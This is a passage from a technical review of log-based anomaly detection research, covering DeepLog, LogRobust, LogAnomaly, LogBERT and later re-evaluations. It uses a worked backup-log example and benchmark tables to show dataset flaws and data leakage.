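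3. **Merge.** The program repeatedly joins the two closest clusters and stops when the distance between them exceeds 0.5. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for logs with no event in common.
4. **Choose.** The representative is the log with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster.

Rosenberg and Moonen measured the reading saved as one minus the number of clusters divided by the number of logs. The largest of their 18 datasets contained 342 failed runs. If a program sorted these into ten clusters, engineers would have 97% less to read. Putting all 342 into one cluster would score higher, at 99.7%, but engineers would see one fault and miss the others. The researchers therefore also checked whether the logs in a cluster had the same cause, using regular expressions written by Cisco's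 engineers that linked each failed run to one known issue.

They concluded that the method also works on this kind of log, but they doubted that a single threshold and weighting would suit every dataset. They tried 357 combinations of these two settings. When they compressed the vectors before clustering, using non-negative matrix factorization (a method related to PCA), accuracy improved and the results depended less on the settings.

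Clustering would hide the fault in the backup log. The vectors (1, 4, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 1, 1) are only 0.05 apart, because the four copy lines dominate both. The weights increase the distance to about 0.29 at most, even if no healthy run printed a retry. That is well below the 0.5 threshold, so the faulty run joins the healthy ones. The engineer would see a representative log that includes the checksum or, if the cluster were already in the knowledge base, no log.

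In the original LogCluster, developers labeled clusters of sessions as normal or anomalous and checked by hand any new session that matched none of them, according to *Try with Simpler* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Many later studies use an automatic version, which learns clusters from normal sessions only and reports any session that matches none of them as an anomaly. Their scores for "LogCluster" therefore don't measure how well the tool worked with engineers involved.

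### Six detectors compared in 2016

By 2016, operators could choose from many published detectors but had little basis for comparing them. He, Zhu and colleagues built six of them for *Experience Report* and ran them on HDFS and BGL, the supercomputer log. The six were PCA, invariant mining, log clustering and three standard supervised methods: logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between normal and faulty vectors. They trained the supervised methods on the first 80% of each log and tested them on the last 20%.

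BGL's lines have no job identifier, so the researchers divided that log into six-hour windows, with a new window starting every hour. They counted a window as anomalous if it contained at least one failure line.

| Detector | HDFS precision | HDFS recall | HDFS F1 | BGL precision | BGL recall | BGL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
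| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SVM | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Log clustering | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| PCA | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Invariant mining | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The supervised methods were almost perfect on HDFS, but they need labels, which operators seldom have. Invariant mining was the only detector to exceed 0.9 on both logs. The running time of log clustering grows with the square of the number of sessions, so the researchers could run it on only part of HDFS.

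PCA found 67% of the HDFS anomalies here, compared with 99% in the original experiment. He and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely cause is that the two groups prepared the counts differently, since Xu and colleagues had found only 60% without the weights.

BGL was harder for nearly every method. It has 385 templates, compared with 29 in HDFS, and each window mixes lines from unrelated jobs. The PCA residuals of normal and anomalous windows overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated them. When the researchers used separate one-hour windows, recall fell to 0.57 for all three supervised methods. The unsupervised methods improved steadily as the windows grew from one hour to twelve. Part of that improvement may come from the labels, because a larger share of windows is labeled anomalous when the windows are longer, as happened on Thunderbird.

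Large windows also leave the engineer with more to read. Six hours of BGL contain about 5,500 lines on average, and a correct alarm means only that at least one of them reports a failure. Invariant mining at least identifies which equation the window broke.

Simple counting methods remained competitive for longer than these scores suggest. Yang and colleagues improved PCA by using the words in the templates, and it reached an average F1 of 0.959 on five datasets, against 0.983 for the best neural detector they tested. All six detectors of 2016, however, used only counts. A backup that reported "finished" before it copied its first file would still have the vector (1, 4, 1, 0, 1), so all six would treat it as healthy. He and colleagues named the order and timing of events as features still to explore, but warned that they are hard to extract when many processes write to the same log.

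## Predicting the next event: neural detectors, 2017 to 2021

The six detectors compared in 2016 did not use the order of the log lines. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) presented a detector that does, using an idea from language processing. A program's code determines the order in which it prints lines, so a log resembles text with a small vocabulary and a strict grammar. A model trained on healthy logs can therefore predict the next line, and a line that doesn't match the prediction may be a sign of a fault.

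### How DeepLog checks a line

DeepLog parses the log, so that each session becomes a sequence of templates, and trains a neural network on normal sessions only. The network takes the last h templates as input and gives every template in the log a probability of coming next:

Pr(next template = k | last h templates)

Suppose h is 3 and a healthy log consists of templates 22, 5, 11, 9, 11 and 26. This yields three training examples: 9 follows 22, 5 and 11; 11 follows 5, 11 and 9; and 26 follows 11, 9 and 11. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the templates that came next. DeepLog uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the templates one at a time and carries information from each step to the next, so a template from several lines back can still affect the prediction.

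When a new line arrives, DeepLog ranks all templates by probability and accepts the line if its template is among the top g. Accepting only the most probable template would be too strict, because a healthy program can print different lines at the same point. For example, a program connecting to another machine may next print "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *". DeepLog flags a session as anomalous if any of its lines fails the test.

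On HDFS, Du and colleagues set h to 10 and g to 9, which gives the network nine guesses per line from only 29 templates. With fewer guesses, false alarms add up. The correct template was among the network's first five guesses for 99.8% of normal lines. An HDFS session has about 19 lines, so if the other 0.2% were spread evenly, five guesses would trigger an alarm in nearly 4% of healthy sessions, while only 2.9% of all sessions are faulty. But a larger g also lowers recall. DeepLog missed one faulty session with five guesses and 619 with nine.

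The researchers trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the log. They compared it with two of the older detectors and with a simple table of how often each template directly followed each of the others in the same training sessions.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed, of 16,838 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 277 | 5,400 | 0.79 |
| Invariant mining | 2,122 | 1,217 | 0.91 |
| Table of which template follows which | 1,360 | 739 | 0.94 |
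| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |

The simple table came within 0.02 of the neural network, so most of the benefit on this log came from taking the order of events into account. DeepLog's advantage was somewhat larger on logs from OpenStack, a system for running virtual machines. One of these logs recorded a script stopping and restarting each machine a random number of times. Invariant mining flagged almost every machine in that log, with a precision of 2%, while DeepLog reached an F1 of 0.98.

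DeepLog takes about a millisecond to check each line, so one workstation can check about 3.6 million lines an hour. Alibaba's 120 million lines an hour would require more than 30 workstations.

### The backup log with two guesses

Suppose DeepLog has learned from healthy backup runs, a few of which printed the retry, and accepts the top two templates. With invented probabilities, it would treat the last two lines of the backup log like this:

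| Last line so far | Predicted next line | Actual next line | Result with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth "Copied file" | copied 0.75, checksum 0.24, retry 0.01 | retry | Alarm (false) |
| Retry | checksum 0.70, copied 0.27, finished 0.03 | finished | Alarm (real) |

The second alarm reveals the missing checksum, but it marks the line "Backup finished for volume 7", which looks ordinary. The engineer therefore also needs to see which line DeepLog expected instead.

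DeepLog would also detect the fault if there were no retry, because "Finished" would then directly follow the last copy, where the model gives it almost no probability. The weighted PCA detector of 2009 would probably have missed the fault in that run. HDFS has a real fault of this kind, the deletion bug that left block records out of date. Du and colleagues note that it appears in a session as a missing line.

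"Retry" and "finished" each rank third, so no value of g gets both lines right. With three guesses, both alarms disappear. A probability threshold would do even worse, since the harmless retry (0.01) is less likely than the "finished" line that reveals the fault (0.03). Du and colleagues suggest setting g to the largest number of branches at any point in the normal workflow. In the backup job, three different lines can follow a copy, so g would be 3 and the fault would go unnoticed.

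In *Recompose Event Sequences vs. Predict Next Events*, Yuan, Liu and Zhu (2021) argue that this weakness affects all detectors that predict the next event. Unusual events can occur in healthy sessions, and some faulty sessions contain none. In one of their examples, a program reads file A twice, closes it and reads it again, without ever having opened it. Each read may still look likely given the lines just before it. Their own detector, DabLog, compresses a whole sequence into a short code and then tries to rebuild the sequence from it. Because DabLog is trained only on healthy sequences, it should rebuild faulty ones badly.

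### Durations and other parameters

The template model does not flag the slow copy, because "Copied file \* in \* ms" is the template it predicts at that point. DeepLog therefore checks the numbers separately. For each template, it records each line's parameter values and the time since the previous line, and a second LSTM predicts the next set of values from the recent ones. DeepLog scales the values to make them comparable and computes the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

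DeepLog decides how large an error is normal by measuring its prediction errors on healthy data set aside for this purpose and fitting a bell curve to them. An error outside, for example, the middle 99% of that curve triggers an alarm. If a model has learned that copies take about 40 milliseconds, the error for a copy that takes 9120 milliseconds will fall far outside that range. DeepLog is therefore the first detector in this history that could find the slow copy.

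Du and colleagues tested the idea by slowing the network twice while OpenStack was creating virtual machines. The errors rose sharply at exactly those two moments for two templates, "Took * seconds to build instance", where the number of seconds was unusually large, and "VM Started", which arrived unusually late. In the diagram DeepLog builds of the normal workflow, "Creating image" is the step before "VM Started", so an engineer could conclude that copying the disk image had taken too long. The test was small, with only two deliberate slowdowns, and the paper reports no precision or recall for this part of DeepLog.

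Many later detectors ignored the numeric values in log lines. LogAnomaly and LogBERT, both described below, use only templates, and LogRobust deletes digits before processing a line, so all three would miss the slow copy.

### Learning from false alarms

When an engineer reports a false alarm, DeepLog updates its network to make that line more likely after the same history. Du and colleagues tested this on BGL, a supercomputer log in which many templates appear only during certain periods, so normal lines that are new to a detector trained on the beginning of the log keep appearing.

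After training on the first 1% of the normal lines, DeepLog found every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of the normal lines, for an F1 of 0.27. Training on the first 10% raised F1 only to 0.28. With feedback, the version trained on 1% reached an F1 of 0.90, and its false-alarm rate fell to 1.7%.

The researchers assumed a user who reports every false alarm, and no engineer took part in the experiment. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7% on BGL's roughly 4.4 million healthy lines, this hypothetical user corrected about 74,000 false alarms, or some 340 a day over the 215 days of the log.

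Feedback can also cause new errors when g is small. If the engineer marks the retry as harmless, its probability of following a copy rises. With two guesses, DeepLog accepts the retry only once its probability exceeds the checksum's 0.24. The checksum then drops to third place, and DeepLog flags it even though every healthy run prints it.

### When developers reword their log lines

DeepLog represents each template only as a number. If a developer changes "Backup finished" to "Backup completed", the new line gets a number that was not in the training data, and DeepLog raises an alarm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, measured how often such changes happen in a large Microsoft service. Over eight versions, the number of templates grew from 2,204 to 2,763, and changed templates made up 30.3% of the total in the last version. When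 the researchers compared the logs of two days about a month apart, more than 90% of the sequences were new. One added line, "Setting OCSSession as *", accounted for 84.2% of the new sequences.

Parsing errors have a similar effect. Drain incorrectly parsed 18.6% of the lines sampled from the service, mostly by dropping or adding a few words. Each such error can create a template that doesn't exist in the code.

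Zhang and colleagues' detector, LogRobust, compares templates by meaning. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from web text so that related words have similar vectors. It then adds up the vectors of a template's words, giving more weight to words that few other templates contain. A template that gains or loses a word therefore keeps nearly the same vector. An LSTM processes the sequence of template vectors forwards and backwards, and an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each line before the network classifies the session as normal or faulty.

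To test this, the researchers trained several detectors on unaltered HDFS sessions and replaced part of the test log with reworded lines.

| Detector | F1 with 5% reworded | F1 with 20% reworded |
|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| PCA | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Invariant mining | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SVM | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Count vectors have no position for a new template, so the researchers gave the older methods one extra position for all new templates. The test suits LogRobust well because the changes inserted or deleted a few words and left the meaning intact. On the Microsoft service's own logs, which had real changes, LogRobust's F1 was 0.84.

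LogRobust also needs labels. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 6,000 normal and 6,000 anomalous sessions, and the anomalous ones are more than a third of all the anomalies in HDFS.

In *LogAnomaly*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2019) dealt with new wording without using labeled faults. They noticed that ordinary word vectors for "up" and "down" are similar because the words occur in the same contexts, although "changed state to up" and "changed state to down" report opposite events. LogAnomaly's vectors take into account synonyms and antonyms, most of which come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Operators add technical pairs such as "interface" and "port".

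When a line matches no known template, LogAnomaly treats it as the known template with the most similar vector, assuming that most new templates are minor variants of old ones. For example, it would match a new line "Backup completed" to the known template "Backup finished". Matching "Checksum mismatch for volume 7" is riskier, because the nearest template may be "Checksum verified for volume 7". Unless someone has listed "mismatch" and "verified" as opposites, LogAnomaly could treat a failed check as a successful one.

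LogAnomaly also brought back the count vectors. Its LSTM receives the recent templates and the number of times each has occurred, so it can learn both the usual order of templates and rules like those that invariant mining finds.

Meng and colleagues trained LogAnomaly and DeepLog on the first half of BGL, which has 257 templates, and tested them on the second half, which has 503. They gave neither detector feedback, which they considered infeasible for large numbers of new templates. LogAnomaly had a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.38 and 0.55 for DeepLog. DeepLog's recall was slightly higher, at 0.98 against 0.93, as one would expect of a detector that flags everything new as suspicious.

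They also ran the detectors for almost four weeks on a network switch at a large cloud provider. On October 13, 2018, the switch's traffic dropped at 15:00, and users' services suffered from 22:15. LogAnomaly raised 29 alarms, all during the incident, starting at 15:59. DeepLog raised 43 alarms, 15 of them false, and invariant mining raised five, three of them false. An alarm more than six hours before the services suffered would have been valuable, but this result comes from one incident on one switch.

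### Missing labels, hidden lines and no parser

PLELog (2021) was an attempt to train a classifier like LogRobust without thousands of labels. As Le and Zhang describe it, PLELog estimates probable labels for unlabeled sessions and trains a recurrent network on these estimates. The network can therefore learn wrong labels. PLELog's developers reported an F1 of 0.96 on HDFS and 0.98 on BGL.

A detector that predicts the next line uses only the lines before it. *LogBERT* (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) also uses the lines after it. It adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to fill in hidden templates in normal sessions. BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that relates every item in a sequence to every other. A second training goal pulls the vectors that represent whole normal sessions toward a common center.

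To check a session, LogBERT hides a random share of the lines and predicts g candidates for each. It flags the session if more than a set number of the hidden lines are not among their candidates. If it hid the retry in the backup log, the remaining lines would include four copies before the gap and "finished" after it, and LogBERT would very likely predict a checksum there. The alarm would be justified, although the retry it marks is harmless. If LogBERT hid only the second and third copies, it would probably predict them correctly and pass the session.

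LogBERT's F1 was 0.82 on HDFS, 0.91 on BGL and 0.97 on Thunderbird. The common center raised the HDFS score by 0.04 and the other two by about 0.01 or less. In the Thunderbird test, 39% of the windows were anomalous, which made high precision much easier to reach.

Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, found that parsers lose information when they encounter unfamiliar words or misidentify which words carry meaning. Their detector, NeuralLog, therefore works without a parser. It turns each raw message into a vector that represents its meaning, and a Transformer classifies the sequence. NeuralLog scored above 0.95 on four public datasets. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) later found that more accurate parsing doesn't necessarily improve detection, which weakens the case for removing the parser.

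### Why the problem looked nearly solved

These are the F1 scores that each detector's developers reported:

| Detector | Main change | HDFS | BGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog (2017) | Predicts the next template | 0.96 | 0.90 with feedback, 0.27 without |
| LogAnomaly (2019) | Adds counts and word meaning | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LogRobust (2019) | Tolerates changed wording | 0.99 | Not reported |
| PLELog (2021) | Estimates missing labels | 0.96 | 0.98 |
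| LogBERT (2021) | Fills in hidden templates | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| NeuralLog (2021) | Skips parsing | Above 0.95 | Above 0.95 |

Five of the six scored above 0.9 on HDFS, and different designs had similar scores. Le and Zhang's tests showed that deep learning had not solved the problem, although, as they wrote in 2022, such results seemed to suggest that it could do so almost perfectly.

Some contrary evidence had already been published. When Guo and colleagues compared LogBERT with older detectors on HDFS, DeepLog scored 0.77 and LogAnomaly 0.56, far below the 0.96 and 0.95 in the original papers. The way they prepared the data may account for part of the drop. Their parser produced 46 templates, but only 15 occurred in the training sessions, so a detector could encounter many normal log lines it had never seen.

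Yuan and colleagues argued that HDFS is too easy a test. The nine most frequent templates make up 98.66% of its lines, so a program that always predicts those nine classifies 85.58% of sessions correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of the time. Their better evidence is that HDFS contains only 28,961 different sequences of up to ten templates, and 13,056 of them occur only in normal sessions. A program could get reasonable results by memorizing those and flagging everything else.

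A harder test split the HDFS templates more finely, for example by block size, into 101 templates, and limited a next-event predictor modeled on DeepLog to its top 10% of guesses. The predictor's F1 was 0.87, while DabLog's was 0.97. In one false alarm, the predictor flagged a healthy session because its block was not the predicted size, the usual 60 to 70 megabytes.

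## The detectors re-tested, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, new detectors routinely scored above 0.9 on the public datasets, but each research group had prepared the logs in its own way. To measure how much this preparation mattered, Le and Zhang ran five neural detectors under the same conditions on the HDFS, BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird logs. The detectors were DeepLog, LogAnomaly, PLELog, LogRobust and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns among neighboring lines. Only LogRobust and the CNN train on labeled faults.

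### Training on future log lines

Many researchers cut a log into windows, shuffle them, train on 80% and test on the rest. This causes data leakage because the detector learns from windows that are later than some of the test windows, which is impossible in real use. Suppose an update to the backup program adds the line "Index rebuilt for volume 7" during the last fifth of the log. After shuffling, about 80% of the windows with this line are in the training data, so the detector learns that the line is normal. If researchers train on the first 80% of the log instead, the detector first encounters the line during the test, as it would after a real update.

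Le and Zhang compared the two methods on one-hour windows of three logs. These are the F1 scores, with a last row calculated for a program that flags every window:

| Detector | BGL, shuffled | BGL, time order | Spirit, shuffled | Spirit, time order | Thunderbird, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 | 0.426 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 0.333 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.483 | 0.937 | 0.609 | 0.371 |
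| PLELog | 0.949 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.841 | 0.400 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| CNN | 0.978 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.941 |
| Flag everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

On BGL, DeepLog wrongly flagged about six of 593 healthy windows when the data was shuffled and about 456 of 810 when it was kept in time order. Its recall was also higher in time order, because it flags every unknown template. LogRobust, which compares templates by meaning and was trained on labeled faults, raised about one false alarm in time order.

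The Spirit scores need more caution. In the shuffled test, 82% of the windows were anomalous, so flagging everything already gave an F1 of 0.90. DeepLog's 0.929 looks excellent, but it wrongly flagged 61% of the healthy windows. In the time-ordered test, only 41% of the windows were anomalous, which by itself lowers F1. (The paper lists these two shares the other way round, but only this order fits its precision scores.)

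The Thunderbird test had 40 windows, eight of them anomalous, and DeepLog flagged all 40. DeepLog flags a window if any line in it is unexpected, and an average hour of this log has about 47,650 lines. Even if one healthy line in 10,000 were unexpected, nearly every window would contain one. The CNN found all eight anomalies and raised one false alarm. A second false alarm would have lowered its F1 from 0.94 to 0.89, so the test is too small to rank detectors with similar scores.

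### Shorter windows, rarer anomalies and wrong labels

Shorter windows give an engineer less to read after each alarm, but they lowered most scores on BGL. When Le and Zhang reduced the windows from one hour to 100 lines, LogRobust's F1 on that log fell from 0.967 to 0.810 and LogAnomaly's from 0.483 to 0.299. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of test windows labeled anomalous, which fell from 17% to 9%.

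Splitting Thunderbird into 100-line windows gave a much larger test, with 27 anomalous windows among 19,919. LogAnomaly and LogRobust both found all 27, but LogAnomaly raised about 1,000 false alarms and LogRobust about 58. The CNN found 18 and raised about two false alarms. An operator who must not miss a fault might prefer LogRobust, although its F1 was lower, at 0.48 against the CNN's 0.77.

*Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) recommends judging each line separately when there is no obvious way to group a log's lines into sequences. This removes the need to choose a window size and points the engineer to a specific line. But a detector that judges lines separately can't detect that a line is missing, such as the checksum line in the backup log.

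Le and Zhang also grouped BGL's lines by the machine that wrote them, and all five detectors then scored above 0.99. They suggest that lines from one machine are more closely related, which makes faults easier to recognize. However, 45% of the resulting sessions were anomalous, and they had been shuffled before the split, so the scores don't show how much the grouping itself helped.

To test rare faults, Le and Zhang varied the share of anomalies in HDFS from 15% to 0.1% by removing sessions. As anomalies became rarer, LogRobust's F1 fell from 0.982 to 0.513, even though the share of healthy sessions it wrongly flagged also fell, from 0.6% to 0.1%. Recall fell to about half for both LogRobust and DeepLog. The remaining anomalies were probably harder to find, since DeepLog never trains on anomalies and so could not have been hurt by having fewer examples. Le and Zhang recommend that researchers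 also report specificity, the share of healthy items that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, because it reveals when a detector gets a high F1 by flagging nearly everything.

Supervised detectors did best in most of these tests, but they depend on correct labels. When Le and Zhang mislabeled 1% of the HDFS training data, the F1 of LogRobust and the CNN fell by more than a third. With 10% mislabeled, LogRobust's F1 was 0.161. Le and Zhang attribute part of the damage to repetition in HDFS, because a wrong label on a common sequence affects many identical sessions. With 1% mislabeled, LogAnomaly's F1 fell only from 0.915 to 0.897.

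DeepLog raised its alarms earliest, after an average of 14 lines in a 100-line window. In one faulty BGL window, it raised an alarm after 11 lines and PLELog after 64. But DeepLog flags about half of the healthy windows, so it will raise many alarms early whether or not it has detected a fault. Its speed may therefore be less of an advantage during an outage than it appears.

### What kinds of anomaly the datasets contain

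Neural detectors such as DeepLog were supposed to improve on counting because they use the order of events. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined whether six public datasets could show this advantage, and concluded that most of the anomalies are not changes of order. Simple techniques were enough to detect most of the anomalies.

One such check looks for templates that never occurred in training. Another measures session length. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that this works well on HDFS. A faulty session there may stop early, in which case a detector can flag it without predicting which line should have come next.

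*Count vector clustering*, a small program from the same research group as the critical review, flags a session if it contains an unknown template or if its template counts differ too much from those of every training session. It ignores the order of events. On HDFS it missed 12 anomalies and raised 376 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.989, compared with the 0.96 that DeepLog's developers reported. On a second version of the HDFS data, the program's developers chose the threshold that gave the best result, which an operator without labels couldn't do.

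Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data*, sorted anomalous lines by what distinguishes them from normal ones:

- **Template anomaly:** the fixed wording reveals the fault, as in "Disk read error on volume 7".
- **Attribute anomaly:** a parameter reveals it. The copy that took 9120 milliseconds is an example.
- **Contextual anomaly:** the line looks normal, but the lines around it do not fit. "Backup finished" without an earlier checksum is an example.

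The researchers gave every anomalous line a score from 0 to 1 for each kind. The template score is a simple share:

template score = (anomalous lines with this template) / (all lines with this template)

If 95 of 100 lines with a template have an anomaly label, the score is 0.95. The attribute score is the highest result from applying the same formula to each parameter value in the line. The contextual score measures how often the set of templates in the ten preceding lines came before an anomalous line. A line counts as an anomaly of a given kind if its score for that kind reaches a threshold, so one line can be of several kinds.

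By this measure, more than 99% of the anomalies in the first five million lines of both Thunderbird and Spirit were template anomalies, even at a threshold of 1.0. In Thunderbird, 226,071 of the 226,287 anomalous lines had the same template. In Spirit, two messages about a failing disk drive made up 99.4% of the anomalies. A detector can therefore find nearly all of these lines by recognizing only one or two kinds of message.

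BGL is more varied, but about 80% of its anomalies were template anomalies at the strictest threshold. At thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, more than 91% also counted as contextual. Most of these could also be identified from their wording, so a detector doesn't necessarily need the context to find them. A burst of identical failure messages can produce a high contextual score because each message has the others as its context.

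The taxonomy also misses the order of the ten lines and how often each template occurs, because it treats the context as a set. If the backup program verified the checksum before it copied the files, the line "Backup finished" would have the same context as in a healthy run.

The three logs had hardly any anomalies that only a parameter revealed. BGL had no attribute anomalies, and those in Thunderbird and Spirit were also template anomalies. A detector that ignores numbers could never find the slow copy, but it loses almost nothing on these tests. Missing-line faults are also absent, because the labels in these logs belong to individual lines, and a line that the program never wrote can't have a label. HDFS includes such faults because its labels apply to whole sessions.

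Wittkopp and colleagues then tested five detectors that don't need labeled faults. DeepLog and A2Log, another neural detector, found almost all the anomalies in Thunderbird. They also beat PCA and invariant mining on all three logs, most clearly on contextual anomalies. On BGL, however, all four detectors scored too low to be much use to an operator, with an F1 of about 0.27 for DeepLog, about 0.3 for A2Log and about 0.15 for the two older methods.

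Other public logs have different limits. The Hadoop dataset has only two workloads and three types of failure, according to *AnomalyGen* (2025), a paper on generating more varied test logs. The dataset contains 54 sessions, 43 of them anomalous, so a program that flagged every session would have an F1 of 0.89.

### Simple models on repeated and unfamiliar data

If most anomalies have unusual wording or counts, simple methods should do nearly as well as neural ones. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since their improved PCA detector had an average F1 only slightly below that of the best neural detector they tested. They split the data without shuffling, and two of their five logs came from outside the public collection, one from a university's network center and one from a motor manufacturer. The result therefore doesn't depend only on leakage or on HDFS.

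Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, compared an LSTM, the type of network DeepLog uses, with several simpler models. These included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects earlier errors. They trained all the models on labeled faults.

The researchers first measured how repetitive the data is. The 575,061 sessions in HDFS have only 589 different count vectors. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as a session in the training data. For a harder test, they put all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, so that every count vector in the test data was new. They also tested on BGL in time order, training on the first 70% of its 100-line windows.

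The scores below are average precision, which measures how close to the top of a ranked list a detector places the real anomalies. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of anomalies in the data, or 0.10 on BGL.

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
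| Random forest, counts | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| XGBoost, counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| LSTM, order of events | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Logistic regression, word vectors | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| XGBoost, word vectors | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The table clearly shows that memorized patterns accounted for much of the detectors' earlier success. With random splits, nearly every method appears to work. On new HDFS patterns, logistic regression on counts had the highest average, though it was next to last in the random test. Results on new patterns varied widely over five runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

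The fall on BGL also qualifies the earlier finding that supervised detectors still perform well when the data is split in time order. More than half of the anomalous test windows contained at least one template that had not occurred in the training period. XGBoost on counts also scored 0.902 on the tenth of the log just after the halfway point but only 0.376 on the next tenth. A single time-ordered split can therefore make a detector look much better or worse than it would over a longer period.

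The LSTM was small and trained for at most five passes over the data, so its scores are weak evidence about larger networks. It was also slower than the tree models. It took 309 seconds to train on HDFS, while XGBoost on counts took about four. Once trained, XGBoost classified 660,000 sessions a second and the LSTM 37,000, not counting the time to parse the log.

An earlier comparison, *Deep Learning or Classical Machine Learning?* (2024) by Yu, Yao and colleagues, came to a similar conclusion. As Xiao and colleagues summarize it, lightweight classical methods were competitive once the resources needed for data preparation and training were included.

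### The case for neural and language-model detectors

Tests on old, repetitive logs hide some advantages of neural detectors. Word vectors, unlike count vectors, can relate a new template to old ones with similar wording. This probably explains why XGBoost scored 0.676 with word vectors and 0.448 with counts on time-ordered BGL. Developers keep changing log statements, so the time-ordered test is closer to real use than a test on shuffled HDFS sessions.

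The word vectors in that test came only from the log's own templates. Of the 1,222 templates that appeared after the training period, 418 contained no known words, so the detector had nothing to compare. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt the vectors with the later templates included, average precision rose from 0.676 to 0.796. An operator wouldn't have those templates in advance, but vectors trained on general text would cover many of the missing words. LogRobust, which uses such vectors, had an F1 of 0.81 on time-ordered 100-line BGL windows in Le and Zhang's test, while the best F1 in Xiao and colleagues' test was 0.49. The two studies split BGL at different points, so the comparison only suggests a benefit.

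Language-model detectors take this idea further by starting from a large model trained on general text. One of them, *LogLLM* (2024), has about 8.1 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. *LogCDM* (2026) presents a detector about a thousandth of that size and lists F1 scores for LogLLM of 0.997 on HDFS, 0.916 on BGL and 0.966 on Thunderbird. LogLLM still outperformed the smaller detector when both ran under the same conditions.

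The value of that lead depends on the log. On randomly split HDFS, LogCDM's F1 was only 0.013 lower, and all the strong small detectors were within 0.005 of one another. When LogCDM's developers switched from random to time-ordered splits, its F1 fell by 0.054 on HDFS and 0.095 on BGL, far more than the 0.013 gap between the two detectors. For a service that writes a hundred million lines an hour, a small gain in F1 may not justify running a model a thousand times larger, though it might if a smaller detector first selected the windows worth checking.

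The need for labels is another argument for neural methods. Random forests and logistic regression need labeled faults. DeepLog and LogAnomaly work without them but performed poorly on unfamiliar log lines. A model that already encodes the meaning of words like "timeout" or "corrupt" should need fewer labeled examples. Xiao and colleagues also cite MetaLog, a detector that learns from one system and adapts to another with a small set of labels.

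Moving a detector to a new system remains difficult. Xiao and colleagues trained XGBoost on HDFS with word vectors and applied it to BGL. Average precision was only 0.191, compared with 0.10 for a random ranking, because 92% of BGL's templates had no word in common with those of HDFS. When they built the word vectors from both systems' templates, average precision rose to 0.325. An operator who then checked the highest-scoring 5% of windows would have found about 16% of the anomalies, and about two-thirds of the windows checked would have been healthy. Count vectors can't be transferred unless someone first matches the two systems' templates. A large language model might do much better than word vectors learned from a few thousand templates, but Xiao and colleagues did not test one.

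### 672 setups without a winner

Operators without labels also have to choose how to prepare the log, which detector to use and what to train it on. In November 2026, Nyyssölä and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these choices for fast unsupervised detectors. They tested every combination of seven datasets, four detectors, three ways of representing a line and eight ways of preparing the data, and ran each of the 672 setups five times.

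All four detectors are simple:

- **KMeans** groups the training data into clusters and measures how far a new item is from the nearest one.
- **Isolation Forest** splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate an item from the rest. Anomalies usually need fewer.
- **The Rarity Model** averages the rarity of an item's terms, much like the rarity score in bits from 2009.
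- **The Out-of-Vocabulary Detector** counts terms that did not occur in training.

The terms could be words, three-character sequences or templates from Drain. The researchers also varied whether the training data contained anomalies, whether they shuffled it, and whether they removed fields such as the timestamp.

Their main measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal item. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, it doesn't require a threshold, which an operator without labels has no reliable way to set. The researchers used the labels to search for a good threshold for the F1 scores below, so these scores are close to a best case.

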